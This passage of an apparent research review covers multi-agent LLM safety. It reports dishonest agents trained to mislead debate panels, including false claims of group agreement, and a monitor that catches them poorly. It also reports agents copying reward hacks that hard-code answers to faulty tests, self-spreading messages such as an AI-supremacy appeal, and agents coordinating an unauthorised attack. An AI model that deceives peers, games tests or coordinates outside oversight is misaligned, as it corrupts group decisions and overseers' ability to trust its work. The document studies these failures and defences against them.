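With the researchers' measure, this threshold is 98.4% for Llama-3.1-70B and 76.5% for Llama-1B. With final accuracy, it is 59% and 34%.

These results have two limitations. The gpt-oss model is newer than Llama-3.1-70B and reasons at length, so part of the gain may come from adding a stronger agent and not just a different one. The test also depends on the dishonest agent carrying out its role. When Gemini 2.5 Flash played this role, it gave no usable first answer in 24% of cases because it kept rechecking its work until it ran out of space. The main results exclude it. Without checking for this failure, an experimenter might have concluded that the panel had resisted an attack when none had occurred.

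### Adding an honest agent to a panel under attack

Nilayam and colleagues also started from panels that already contained a dishonest copy of their own model, and replaced one of the two honest copies with an honest gpt-oss agent. They took the questions that every honest agent had initially answered correctly and counted how often at least one of those agents ended up wrong:

| Original model and task | No dishonest agent | Dishonest copy | Dishonest copy and honest gpt-oss |
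|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, hard mathematics | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1, science | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

The honest newcomer, gpt-oss, lowered the rate each time, so Nilayam and colleagues describe mixing models as a defence. However, the last column includes gpt-oss's own answers, so part of the drop may come from gpt-oss rarely abandoning a right answer rather than from it protecting the remaining copy. Tracking the same copy in both panels would settle this.

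On hard mathematics, the dishonest copy changed which answers the honest GPT-4.1 agents got right, but not the total, which was 1,173 with and without it. Seventy-eight answers were right only without the dishonest copy, and another 78 were right only with it. In some discussions it kept the others on a wrong answer, while in others its presence kept them from changing a right answer to a wrong one.

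### Number, ability, length and style of opposing messages

*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler arrangement to test what makes an agent give in to others. One deciding agent reads a single message from each of five others and then answers, with no further discussion. The researchers instructed between zero and five of the others to argue for the same wrong option. The table shows the deciding agent's accuracy on social science exam questions when all six agents ran the same model.

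| Dishonest agents out of five | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Qwen2.5-14B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | 67.0% | 66.5% | 61.5% |
| 1 | 75.0% | 67.5% | 66.5% | 61.5% |
| 2 | 73.5% | 63.5% | 65.5% | 57.0% |
| 3 | 66.0% | 57.5% | 51.0% | 36.0% |
| 4 | 54.5% | 43.5% | 35.5% | 17.5% |
| 5 | 41.5% | 35.0% | 16.5% | 0.5% |

One dishonest message among five barely changed accuracy, but accuracy fell much faster once the dishonest agents were in the majority. This resembles the conformity that honest agents show. The deciding agent's instructions may have strengthened this effect, because they asked for an answer based on the other agents' responses.

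The reasoning model o4-mini was also vulnerable when Ko and colleagues gave it questions about race and ethnicity that test for social bias. When the text didn't contain enough information to answer the question, the model's accuracy fell from 98.6% with two dishonest agents to 66.8% with three. The drop was smaller, from 98.8% to 88.4%, when the text contained the answer.

Stronger models made more effective opponents. On exam questions with three dishonest opponents, a Qwen2.5-7B agent scored 29.9% against copies of itself, 25.2% against GPT-4o agents, and 22.6% against agents using the larger Qwen2.5-14B. Ko and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5-14B was more effective than GPT-4o because models from the same family find one another more persuasive. But on the social bias questions, GPT-4o lowered the same agent's performance more than Qwen2.5-14B did.

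A single dishonest agent was more effective when it wrote three paragraphs while the honest agents wrote one sentence each. Lengthening the dishonest message from one sentence to three paragraphs lowered Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 81.4% to 71.9% on questions about gender whose text contained the answer, but by less than two percentage points on exam questions.

Ko and colleagues had three dishonest agents appeal to their credentials, to logic or to emotion. None of these styles made the messages more effective against Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-14B was more susceptible, especially to credentials and logic on exam questions. All three styles lowered its accuracy on the ambiguous bias questions, by up to 7 points. A more capable model may pick up more of the cues that make a message seem credible.

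Nilayam and colleagues found no such trend when they varied a dishonest agent's message from a bare wrong answer to an elaborate false derivation. An honest GPT-4.1 agent abandoned a right answer on 7.5%, 5.4%, 5.8% and 10.0% of questions as the messages became more elaborate. They used only 100 questions per version, and GPT-4.1 had hardly reacted to the dishonest agent, so they could have missed a moderate effect.

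Whether a dishonest agent misleads the others can depend as much on the set-up as on what it says. *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems* describes a team leader agent that works with a misleading adviser. The wording of the instructions, the task, the number and order of the agents, and even their names strongly affected whether the leader accepted the wrong solution. A susceptibility rate measured in one set-up may therefore not apply to another.

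### Agents trained to persuade

In Ko and colleagues' experiment, a lone dishonest agent that wrote one sentence had almost no effect. Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) report much larger effects in *When collaboration fails*. They found that a single persuasive agent could lower a system's accuracy by 10–40% and raise agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Adding agents or rounds didn't reliably help, and neither did simple defensive instructions.

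In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared several such attacks on the same panel. Three honest agents running Qwen3.5-9B discussed 400 difficult exam questions with one dishonest agent, in three repetitions. They also tested whether a monitor, a separate model that reads the transcript, could identify the dishonest agent.

| Dishonest agent | Honest agents' accuracy | Debates in which the monitor identified it |
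|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | – |
| Kraidia and colleagues' method | 56.4% | 30.0% |
| Strongest earlier method | 42.8% | 58.7% |
| Ju and colleagues' method | 25.4% | 13.0% |

Ju and colleagues trained their dishonest agent using a model that imitated the honest agents, and used the same model during the debate to predict which of several messages would work best. Without the training or the prediction step, the dishonest agent lowered accuracy only to 61.0%. A test that only instructs an ordinary model to mislead can therefore greatly underestimate the danger.

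The trained agent used familiar techniques. It wrote derivations that seemed to lead to the wrong answer, expressed confidence in that answer, and falsely claimed that the group already agreed. The last technique exploits conformity without needing a real majority.

The monitor was a weak safeguard. It accused an agent in 20.5% of debates that had no dishonest agent. If half of all debates contained the trained attacker, the monitor would accuse honest agents more often than it caught the attacker.

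Ju and colleagues then tried four defences. Three filter what an agent receives. One discards outlying values, another takes account of confidence, and the third judges the content of messages. The fourth defence, adversarial training, further trains the honest agents on debates in which the dishonest agent attacked them.

| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
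| None | 68.9% | 25.4% |
| Filtering outlying values | 68.4% | 46.1% |
| Filtering by confidence | 67.9% | 32.3% |
| Filtering by content | 68.3% | 36.8% |
| Adversarial training | 71.3% | 68.8% |

The filters recovered less than half of the lost accuracy, while adversarial training recovered nearly all of it. Adversarial training also raised accuracy under the strongest earlier attack from 42.8% to 68.1%. However, Ju and colleagues did not retrain their dishonest agent against the adversarially trained panel, and doing so might make its attack more effective.

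Limiting which agents can talk to each other may also help. In a separate game where agents had to agree on a number, the attack failed when the dishonest agent could reach only one other agent. However, such limits also slow the spread of facts from honest agents.

### Four scouts, one of which lies

An agent debating exam questions can often check an argument for itself, but Anthropic tested a situation in which it can't. In each episode, a listener agent makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it can't observe. It relies on four scripted scouts that don't respond to it. Each scout reports on part of the world, and the parts overlap. One scout lies at a fixed rate about things that matter to the decision, and nobody tells the listener that any source may be unreliable.

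A listener can find the liar when participants report on the same things. Suppose Scout A reports that the north road is blocked and Scout B reports that it is clear. The listener knows that one of them is wrong, but not which. If Scout C has also seen the road and reports that it is clear, A is probably the liar, and the listener should discount A's later reports too.

Anthropic compared the listener with two simple policies. One trusts everyone and averages all the reports. The other learns who lies, and ignores a scout once its reports have contradicted those of two others. The gap between the two policies is the value of finding the liar, and the share of it that a listener recovers is

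(listener − trust everyone) / (learn who lies − trust everyone).

For instance, if the policies scored 0.60 and 0.90, a listener with 0.85 accuracy would recover 83% of the gap, and one with 0.62 accuracy would recover 7%.

As the scout lied more often, Claude Mythos 5's accuracy in choosing routes held near 0.85, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 0.62. Newer models recovered more of the gap, and Anthropic found the same ordering in four scenarios. Because the scouts were scripted, the experiment measures how well a model notices contradictions over time. It doesn't show how the model would respond to a liar that argues back, as the trained agent in Ju and colleagues' debates did.

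One criticism of the design is that it has only one liar. If A and D both report that the road is blocked while B and C report that it is clear, each scout contradicts two others, and the policy that learns who lies can no longer single anyone out. If three scouts lie together, the honest one looks like the liar. A stronger test would use perhaps 30 to 50 sources and vary the total separately from the share that collude. More honest sources should help at first, but accuracy might drop sharply once the colluding group is large enough for its members to confirm one another's reports.

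### Why more scepticism isn't enough

Anthropic argues that making agents more sceptical of everything they hear can't solve the problem of a dishonest participant, because sceptical agents would also dismiss an honest member whose unique fact should change the group's decision. Less trust would reduce deception but worsen hidden-profile failures, and more trust would do the opposite.

Nilayam and colleagues' data allow a rough test of this argument. An agent that never changed its answer would keep its initial accuracy whether the newcomer was honest or not. The next table compares this extreme scepticism with what the agents did. The last column gives the probability of dishonesty above which never changing an answer would have been better.

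| Model that listened | Points gained with an honest newcomer | Points lost with a dishonest newcomer | Break-even probability of dishonesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 27.3 | 21.9 | 55% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.5 | 2.0 | 73% |
| Llama-1B | 1.2 | 9.0 | 12% |

Ignoring newcomers helps the two larger models only if most newcomers are dishonest. Llama-1B gains so little from honest help that it should ignore newcomers even if only one in five is dishonest. The argument against general scepticism therefore depends on how well an agent uses good advice. The figures are approximate, since the agents might have changed some answers without the newcomer.

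These were also questions that each agent could attempt alone. Scepticism does more harm when the decisive facts are known only to individual agents. In the hiring example, four agents that ignored one another's claims would always choose Reed, however good the evidence for Moss.

The argument is strongest against scepticism that treats all claims alike. Suppose agents hear 100 claims that nobody else can confirm, of which 80 are true and 20 are lies. An agent that accepts 90% of all claims believes 72 truths and 18 lies. If it accepts only 40%, it believes 32 truths and 8 lies. It avoids 10 lies but loses 40 truths. An agent that can partly tell truths from lies, and accepts 85% of the truths and 20% of the lies, believes 68 truths and 4 lies.

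Anthropic's own results suggest that models can improve in this second way. Mythos 5 was best at both resisting the lying scout and using private facts in hidden-profile tasks. But the two tests differ in many other ways, and Anthropic didn't vary a model's scepticism while holding the rest constant. To test this directly, one could give the same model trusting, neutral and sceptical instructions and run both tasks with each. If Anthropic is right, the sceptical version should be better at resisting the lying scout and worse at using private facts.

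The same test would be useful for adversarial training. Ju and colleagues trained agents to prefer the answer they had given when nobody attacked them, whether or not it was right. This didn't lower accuracy on ordinary exam questions. But on a hidden-profile task, an agent should change its answer when another member reveals a decisive fact, and Ju and colleagues didn't test whether their trained agents still would.

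### Trusting some sources more than others

Anthropic's alternative is conditional trust, in which an agent decides how much to believe a claim based on its source and the evidence for it. Human institutions do this in different ways. Courts, for example, give less weight to testimony from people with an interest in the outcome but still protect a lone witness.

An agent could give more weight to members with good track records. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether small models do this when they see five past rounds in which one of two other agents was always right and the other always wrong. The researchers trained the models on such histories, then reversed the roles in the final round, so that the previously reliable agent was wrong and the other was right.

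When the agents showed their reasoning, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on mathematics problems fell only from 86.5% to 81.1%. A model that relied on track records would probably have followed the formerly reliable agent and done much worse, so Qwen2.5-3B was mostly judging the current messages and ignoring the history. When both agents were wrong, its accuracy fell to 48.7%.

Zhou and colleagues then had the model first write a profile of each agent from the history alone, and then use these profiles to judge the new answers. When Qwen2.5-3B was given only the other agents' answers, this raised its accuracy on a coding benchmark from 50.0% to 75.7% without extra training. Few real agents are always right or always wrong, so the gain would probably be smaller in practice. Relying more on track records also makes a model easier for a formerly reliable agent to mislead.

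**Reputation.** *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) distinguishes reputation, a public record of past behaviour, from trust, the private standard that someone sets for a particular task. It warns that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks. A dishonest agent can also build a high reputation by behaving well, then use that reputation to mislead.

*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a geometry problem to illustrate the danger of weighting votes by reputation. Seven honest agents give the right answer, and three dishonest agents with excellent reputations give the same wrong one. If each honest vote has a weight of 1 and each dishonest vote a weight of 3, the wrong answer wins by 9 to 7. With equal weights, the right answer would have won by 7 to 3.

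Zhang and colleagues' system, MiniRep, combines an agent's history with an assessment of its current answer, and limits the combined influence of agents that run the same model. They tested it on mathematics questions under 112 conditions, covering every combination of seven types of attack, four mixes of models and four choices of which agents were dishonest. It averaged 62.0%, compared with 54.4% for the best alternative, and scored higher than every alternative in 84 conditions. But MiniRep scores an answer partly by how far the other agents agree with it. This helps against a single dishonest agent, but the conflict between trust and scepticism remains because it could also penalise an honest agent that has evidence the others lack.

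Influence would be a poor basis for an agent's reputation, because it could reward an agent for rarely changing its verdict, even if that agent is less accurate than others. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, all the agents were honest. Grok-4.20 changed its verdict in only 1.3% of cases and was among the least accurate of the three agents, yet the other two cited its reasoning 446 times when changing their verdicts.

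**Source checks.** A panel can also check the claim itself and rely less on who made it. If Agent A in the hiring example reports that Moss halved accidents at another warehouse, the others could ask for the accident records. When an honest member is the only one who knows a fact, this protects them better than comparing sources, because no other member can confirm it. If A's checkable claims have been true, the others have some reason to believe this one, but a careful liar would lie only when nobody could check.

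A source check is useful only if it establishes that the attached document is genuine and supports the claim. Kraidia and colleagues found that letting agents retrieve supporting material could strengthen the attack, because even poor material made flawed arguments look more credible.

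## Cheating and biases that spread from agent to agent

A bad practice can spread between agents without any of them recommending it, whereas a dishonest agent has to persuade the others. It can be enough for agents to see one another's finished work or to interact repeatedly, as agents that work together often do. This resembles conformity in question answering, except that agents pick up a way of working or a shared habit rather than an answer.

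### A defective test and a shared record

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how agents learn to cheat from one another's code. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of automated tests, one of which was wrong. Suppose the program should add two numbers, but a test expects 2 + 3 to give 6, so a correct program fails. An honest agent can submit the correct program anyway, or stop and report the faulty test, while a cheating agent adds a rule that returns 6 for the inputs 2 and 3. Researchers call this cheating reward hacking, and the instructions in every experiment forbade it.

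Agents in teams could also open a shared record of their teammates' code. In most experiments, code was automatically labeled "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it didn't. No correct program could pass, so honest work was labeled "rejected" while code that cheated to pass was labeled "accepted".

In many of the 17 experiments, Vaid planted the record. Copies of one model received the same problems and differed only in what they saw, which works like random assignment because the copies are interchangeable. Vaid also fixed each experiment's design and predictions in advance.

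When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid found that most of this difference came from a sentence telling teams that the system would accept any program that passed the tests they could see. Lone agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents given an empty record but not the sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

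Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This difference probably overstates the effect of exposure, because these teams had produced their own records. A problem that tempts one agent to cheat is likely to tempt its teammates too, so the agents that saw a cheat were probably working on more tempting problems.

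The planted records avoid this difficulty. The table shows how many agents cheated when Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

One example was enough to produce most of the increase in all three models.

The paper's total of 20,111 agents counts each agent once per round. One experiment ran 408 agents through three rounds, and another ran 2,292 through four. Counting each agent only once gives a total of about 12,400. Four-fifths of the 20,111 ran a single model, gpt-5.6-luna, so most of the detailed findings below apply to that model.

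### Rejected cheats and warnings

Labelling a cheat as rejected reduced copying, but most agents still copied it. Adding a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater cut the copying rate from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

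Vaid suggests that agents may take an accepted cheat as permission, or may just learn from it a method that works. The sentence about acceptance supports the first explanation, since it led lone agents to cheat without showing them any code. Agents also copied rejected cheats, which supports the second. Both probably contribute, which would explain why changing the label removes only part of the effect.

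Agents cheated about as often when the cheater recommended its approach in the team chat (53 of 84) as when it stayed silent (54 of 84). When an honest agent gave a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, the number fell to 18. But the warning had to come before the system accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record contained an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% if it contained an accepted one.

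Vaid therefore recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests, because agents can't write special rules for tests they can't see. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might also help, but Vaid did not test this.

### New problems and larger networks

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on the next problem, even though the record for that problem was empty. Within one conversation, 70% of them cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. The difference mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes (39% compared with 32%).

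To test how far cheating would spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest work. Among the remaining agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. When they posted warnings, it ended at 12%.

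On a second problem, which supplied a third of the submissions, no agent cheated, although these networks also contained a planted cheater. Two problems are too few to tell how often a cheat would spread through a network of this size.

### Which models copy cheats

Every OpenAI model that Vaid tested cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, and so did two small open models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

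This result doesn't establish that Claude models in general resist cheating, because Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found nearly the opposite order with earlier versions. They trained small open models until the models cheated, then showed their code to other models as examples from a teammate. After ten examples from one of the trained models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated 85% of the time, Claude Opus 5 17% and GPT-5.5 0.4%. Opus 4.7 cheated only 19% of the time when the examples showed a different kind of cheat.

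GPT-5.5's low rate also applied only to its first attempt. When that attempt failed and the model received the test results, it then cheated in about 25% of cases, which a test that stops after one submission would miss.

Hu and colleagues also worked out when a rare cheat becomes more common as agents learn from one another's accepted programs. Each agent sees k of these programs. Let θ be the probability that it cheats after seeing exactly one cheat among them, and u the probability that it passes the tests when it sees none. From one generation of agents to the next, the share of cheats among accepted programs is multiplied by about

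R = kθ / u.

Suppose 2% of accepted programs are cheats and each agent sees five programs. About 10% of agents then see a cheat, and if one in ten of those copies it, 1% of all agents cheat. Cheats will make up about 1.2% of the next set of accepted programs on easy tasks, where 80% of agents succeed honestly, and about 5% on hard tasks, where 20% do. R is therefore 0.6 on easy tasks and 2.5 on hard ones, so cheating dies out on easy tasks and spreads on hard ones even though agents are equally likely to copy a cheat they see.

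The formula fits the observation that cheating generally faded in chains of agents working on the full set of tasks but persisted in several chains working on hard ones. Vaid's problems are more extreme, because no honest program could be accepted. In a system with sound tests, honest work would usually dilute the cheats.

Code review gives some protection against cheating. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, asking agents to check their own code reduced cheating in every model tested. Separate reviewers blocked most cheats, but even the best reviewers rejected some genuine solutions.

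### Preferences that no agent started with

Repeated contact can also give a group a preference that its members lacked. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 copies of a model play a naming game. Every turn, two randomly chosen agents each name a letter without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. An agent remembers up to five of its own turns and doesn't know that it belongs to a larger group.

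The whole group ends up using the same letter, even though neither letter is better than the other. Over many games, one letter wins more often, whereas each would win equally often if the agents had no preference.

Ashery and colleagues traced the cause using Llama-3.1-70B agents that chose between the letters Q and M. The agents chose M 50.8% of the time on their first turn and 48.7% on their second, and neither figure differed significantly from 50%. On their third turn, they chose M 56.3% of the time.

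By the third turn, each agent had two earlier turns to remember. The table shows how often agents chose M on that turn after each possible history. The two histories in each row are the same except that Q and M are swapped, so the two percentages would average 50% if an agent treated the letters alike.

| First two turns | Agent began with Q | Agent began with M | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two mismatches | 54.9% | 84.8% | 69.9% |
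| Mismatch, then match | 100.0% | 0.4% | 50.2% |
| Match, then mismatch | 93.6% | 15.9% | 54.8% |
| Two matches | 1.1% | 99.9% | 50.5% |

Most of the preference for M comes from the first row. Suppose an agent fails with Q because its partner plays M, then switches to M and fails because its partner plays Q. It returns to Q 45.1% of the time. An agent that fails first with M and then with Q returns to M 84.8% of the time, so together the two agents choose M more often than Q.

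M is then slightly more common, so agents that play it are more likely to match. After a match, an agent is almost certain to repeat its letter, which makes M even more common. Asking each agent for its choice before the game begins would not reveal this preference.

A group's starting position can matter as much as its members' preferences. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) let 50 copies of Gemma 3 27B see one another's positions on how to classify gender (*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*). When the agents started evenly split, they consistently moved to one side. When 90% started on the other side, almost every group stayed there. The starting position made no difference when the agents chose between renewable energy and fossil fuels.

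### How group size changes the outcome

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) extended the naming game to four models and eleven pairs of words, many of them socially sensitive. They measured how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history, then used these probabilities to simulate groups far too large to run with live models. In smaller groups, the simulations closely matched games between live agents.

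Interaction strengthened some individual preferences, created others and reversed a few. For groups of GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African", neither word had an advantage at the start. The probability that the group settled on "African" then depended on its size:

| Agents in the group | Groups that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

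A few chance matches early on can decide the result in a small group, but in a large one they largely cancel out and the small systematic preference decides. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

Group size can change which word the agents favour. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". A developer who tested five agents would have predicted the wrong word for a group of six.

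These games have no subject matter and no correct answer, and all the agents run the same model. Flint and colleagues found that size had a similar effect when agents gave short reasons for their choices, but they did not test mixed groups. It is unclear how strong the effect would be if the agents had evidence to discuss.

### Harmful ideas that are easy to stop

Other experiments suggest that some harmful spread is easy to prevent. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead an agent to pass them on. They used a model to rewrite messages carrying these ideas over many generations and kept the versions that spread best. One agent then tried to convert five others working on a shared coding project.

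Papadopoulos and colleagues found that harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones. A message calling for AI supremacy persuaded Gemini 3 Flash agents but not Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4, while a message about protecting whales spread among both Gemini and Haiku agents. In a second setting, where agents met in pairs and kept only their files between meetings, some messages that asked for a specific action spread steadily, including harmful ones. Adding a one-paragraph warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions stopped these messages completely, even after the researchers tried to evolve messages that could overcome it. They also found no evidence of very successful spread on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

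In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson cites this work as evidence that the risk is currently easy to reduce. Anderson adds that the result may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate the ideas that would arise and spread in real groups.

The results are compatible with Vaid's because the two kinds of spread differ. A mind virus arrives as a request, which an agent can recognise and refuse. Vaid's agents received no request. They saw a method that their instructions already prohibited but that the system had apparently approved. A warning may be even harder to write for influences that have no visible content. *Thought Virus* (2026) reports that an agent biased by seemingly unrelated text passed the bias through a network of six agents, and that the bias weakened as it spread but persisted.

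In July 2026, OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a multi-day attack on the AI company Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research (2026) investigated the incident. Anderson notes that one agent cited its peers' actions as a reason to continue, but that agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unknown how strongly the agents influenced each other.

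### Testing for spread

To address that uncertainty, an experimenter can give copies of an agent the same tasks and randomly assign each copy to see no earlier work, legitimate work or a bad practice. Whether the bad practice is labelled as approved should vary separately, because agents may respond to the approval as well as to the example. An agent should write the example. In one of Vaid's comparisons, 48 of 84 agents copied a cheat written by another agent, but only 11 of 84 copied one written by the experimenters.

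The test group should also be as large as the one people will use, because the naming games show that results from a small group can't safely be extended to a larger one. Size doesn't make every failure worse, though. With an empty record, none of 155 agents cheated in teams of 7, and only 2 of 159 did in teams of 256.

Testing at full size takes a lot of compute because agents that influence one another don't provide independent evidence. A game among 1,000 agents that ends with everyone choosing the same word counts as only one result. If 24 of 40 such games end with one word and 16 with another, the difference could easily be due to chance.

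## Agents assigned to represent different cultures

In the naming games, neither letter was better, so it didn't matter which one the group chose. Many real questions also have no correct answer, but people care about them and disagree, for example over how far religion should shape the law. A developer who wants a panel to reflect this disagreement can give each agent a cultural persona, an instruction to answer as a member of a particular culture would.

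The panel can misrepresent people if its agents never express the views of their assigned cultures, or if they express those views at first but abandon them during discussion. In the experiments so far, most of the loss occurs before the discussion begins.

### The World Values Survey

Most researchers who test cultural personas use the World Values Survey as their record of what people in different cultures think. It asks people in dozens of countries about religion, family, politics, work and trust, and respondents answer in their native or regional language (*Aligned but Flattened*, 2026). The latest wave dates from 2017–2022 (*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, 2026), so a model could lose points for reflecting more recent opinion.

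The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel use ten of the survey's questions to score people on two dimensions. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, authority and family norms, to secular-rational values, such as science and individual choice. The other runs from survival values, which prioritise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise tolerance, trust and participation. The dimensions are separate, so a religious person may score high or low on self-expression.

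### Value alignment and value diversity

*Beyond Alignment* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores a panel on two properties. Value alignment is how closely an agent's survey answers match those of its assigned culture. Value diversity is how much the agents' answers differ from one another.

Each answer becomes a number for its place on an ordered scale, so the options of a four-point question run from 0 to 3. If x is an agent's list of answers and μ lists the most common answers in its culture, the agent's alignment is

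1 − √Σ(xₖ − μₖ)² / √ΣΔₖ²,

where Δₖ is the largest possible difference on question k, which is 3 for a four-point question. The diversity of two agents with answers x and y is

√Σ(xₖ − yₖ)² / √ΣΔₖ².

A panel's alignment is the average over its agents, and its diversity is the average over all pairs.

Suppose two agents answer three questions on a scale from 0 to 3, one with (0, 1, 3) and the other with (1, 1, 1). Their answers differ by 1, 0 and 2, so the squared differences add up to 5. The largest possible total is 3 × 3² = 27, so the distance between the agents is √5 / √27 = 0.43. Xu and colleagues multiply the scores by 100, which gives 43.

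A panel can score well on alignment and badly on diversity, or the reverse. Suppose that on a four-point question, the most common answer is 0 in one culture and 3 in another. If the agents representing these cultures answer 1 and 2, respectively, their alignment is 67 but their diversity is only 33, compared with 100 for the two cultures. If they answer 3 and 0 instead, their diversity is 100 but their alignment is 0.

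### Panels less varied than the cultures they represent

Xu and colleagues gave 223 survey questions to panels of five agents representing Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand. They tested 18 models, using the same model for all five agents in each panel. No panel matched the diversity of the five countries' most common answers.

| Source of the answers | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Most common human answers | 44.07 |
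| Gemini 2.5 Pro (highest of 18 models) | 36.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.44 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.06 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (lowest of 18 models) | 20.44 |

The 18 panels averaged 28.8. Newer models did not reliably do better, and GPT-5.4 scored lower than two older and smaller OpenAI models.

Across the 18 panels, diversity and alignment had a correlation of −0.12, so a developer who checks only alignment would learn little about diversity. With so few panels, the 95% interval runs from −0.56 to 0.37, so a moderate relationship in either direction is possible. The two scores also can't be independent when alignment is high. Because both are distances, a panel's diversity can differ from the human diversity of 44.07 by at most twice the panel's average shortfall in alignment. With an average alignment of 90, diversity could be anywhere between 24 and 64, and with perfect alignment it would have to be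 44.07.

The size of the gap between models and people is uncertain because part of the models' measured diversity is random variation in text generation. When Xu and colleagues assigned all five agents to China, the panels still scored between 4.57 and 15.21, depending on the model. If this noise is unrelated to culture, the squares of the cultural and random distances add, so a panel measured at 30 with noise of 12 would score √(30² − 12²) = 27.5 without the noise. The true gap would then be slightly larger than the measured one.

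The human figure may be too high, however, because it uses only each country's most common answer. Suppose 41% of people in one country choose the lowest option and 39% the highest, and in another country the percentages are reversed. The two populations hold nearly the same views, but their most common answers are as far apart as possible.

Xu and colleagues scored all 1.89 million ways of assigning the 18 models to the five countries. The most diverse combination scored 1.65 points above the best panel using a single model, which closes about a fifth of the remaining gap to the human figure. This gain is probably overestimated, because picking the highest of so many scores favours combinations that benefited from random variation. Choosing different countries did not solve the problem either. With three of the newest models, the most diverse of 11,628 sets of five countries scored between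 29.2 and 35.5.

To test whether diversity affects decisions, Xu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 agents a budgeting task. Each agent voted for four of 13 public projects, which ranged from security cameras to mental health services, and the researchers repeated the vote 20 times. One panel represented the least diverse set of five countries, and the other represented the most diverse set. The less diverse panel gave most of its votes to a few projects, while the more diverse panel spread its votes much more widely. However, the panels represented different countries, and real people from the less diverse set might also have agreed more. The agents voted separately, so the task doesn't measure an effect of discussion.

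### Personas that fail from the start

Survey answers don't show whether an agent expresses its assigned values in conversation. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, tested this with about 1,200 personas, each based on one respondent to the World Values Survey. Each persona included the respondent's personal details, a high, medium or low position on each of the two value dimensions, and a randomly chosen communication style. The agents talked in pairs about topics such as limits on farmers' water use, with about six conversations per agent. A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, read the transcripts and rated each agent's position on both dimensions.

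| Model | Expressed its assigned values in the first two conversations | Values had changed over all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% |

With each model, more than half of the personas failed from the start, and only 2% to 6% drifted later. If agents that seem balanced also count as successes, GPT-4o's success rate rises to 52.5%, but the other two models' rates stay below 50%.

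Two features of the experiment may have kept measured drift low. The prompt for every message restated the persona's values and described values as "deeply ingrained". The judge also rated the early conversations and the whole history, which included them, in a single response. A judge that saw the two periods separately might have found more change.

The percentages depend on a judge model whose ratings agreed only moderately with those of two human annotators (0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Another judge model, GPT-5.2, scored 0.10 on the same comparison. Atif and colleagues therefore treat the percentages as approximate and rely on the contrast between frequent early failure and rare drift.

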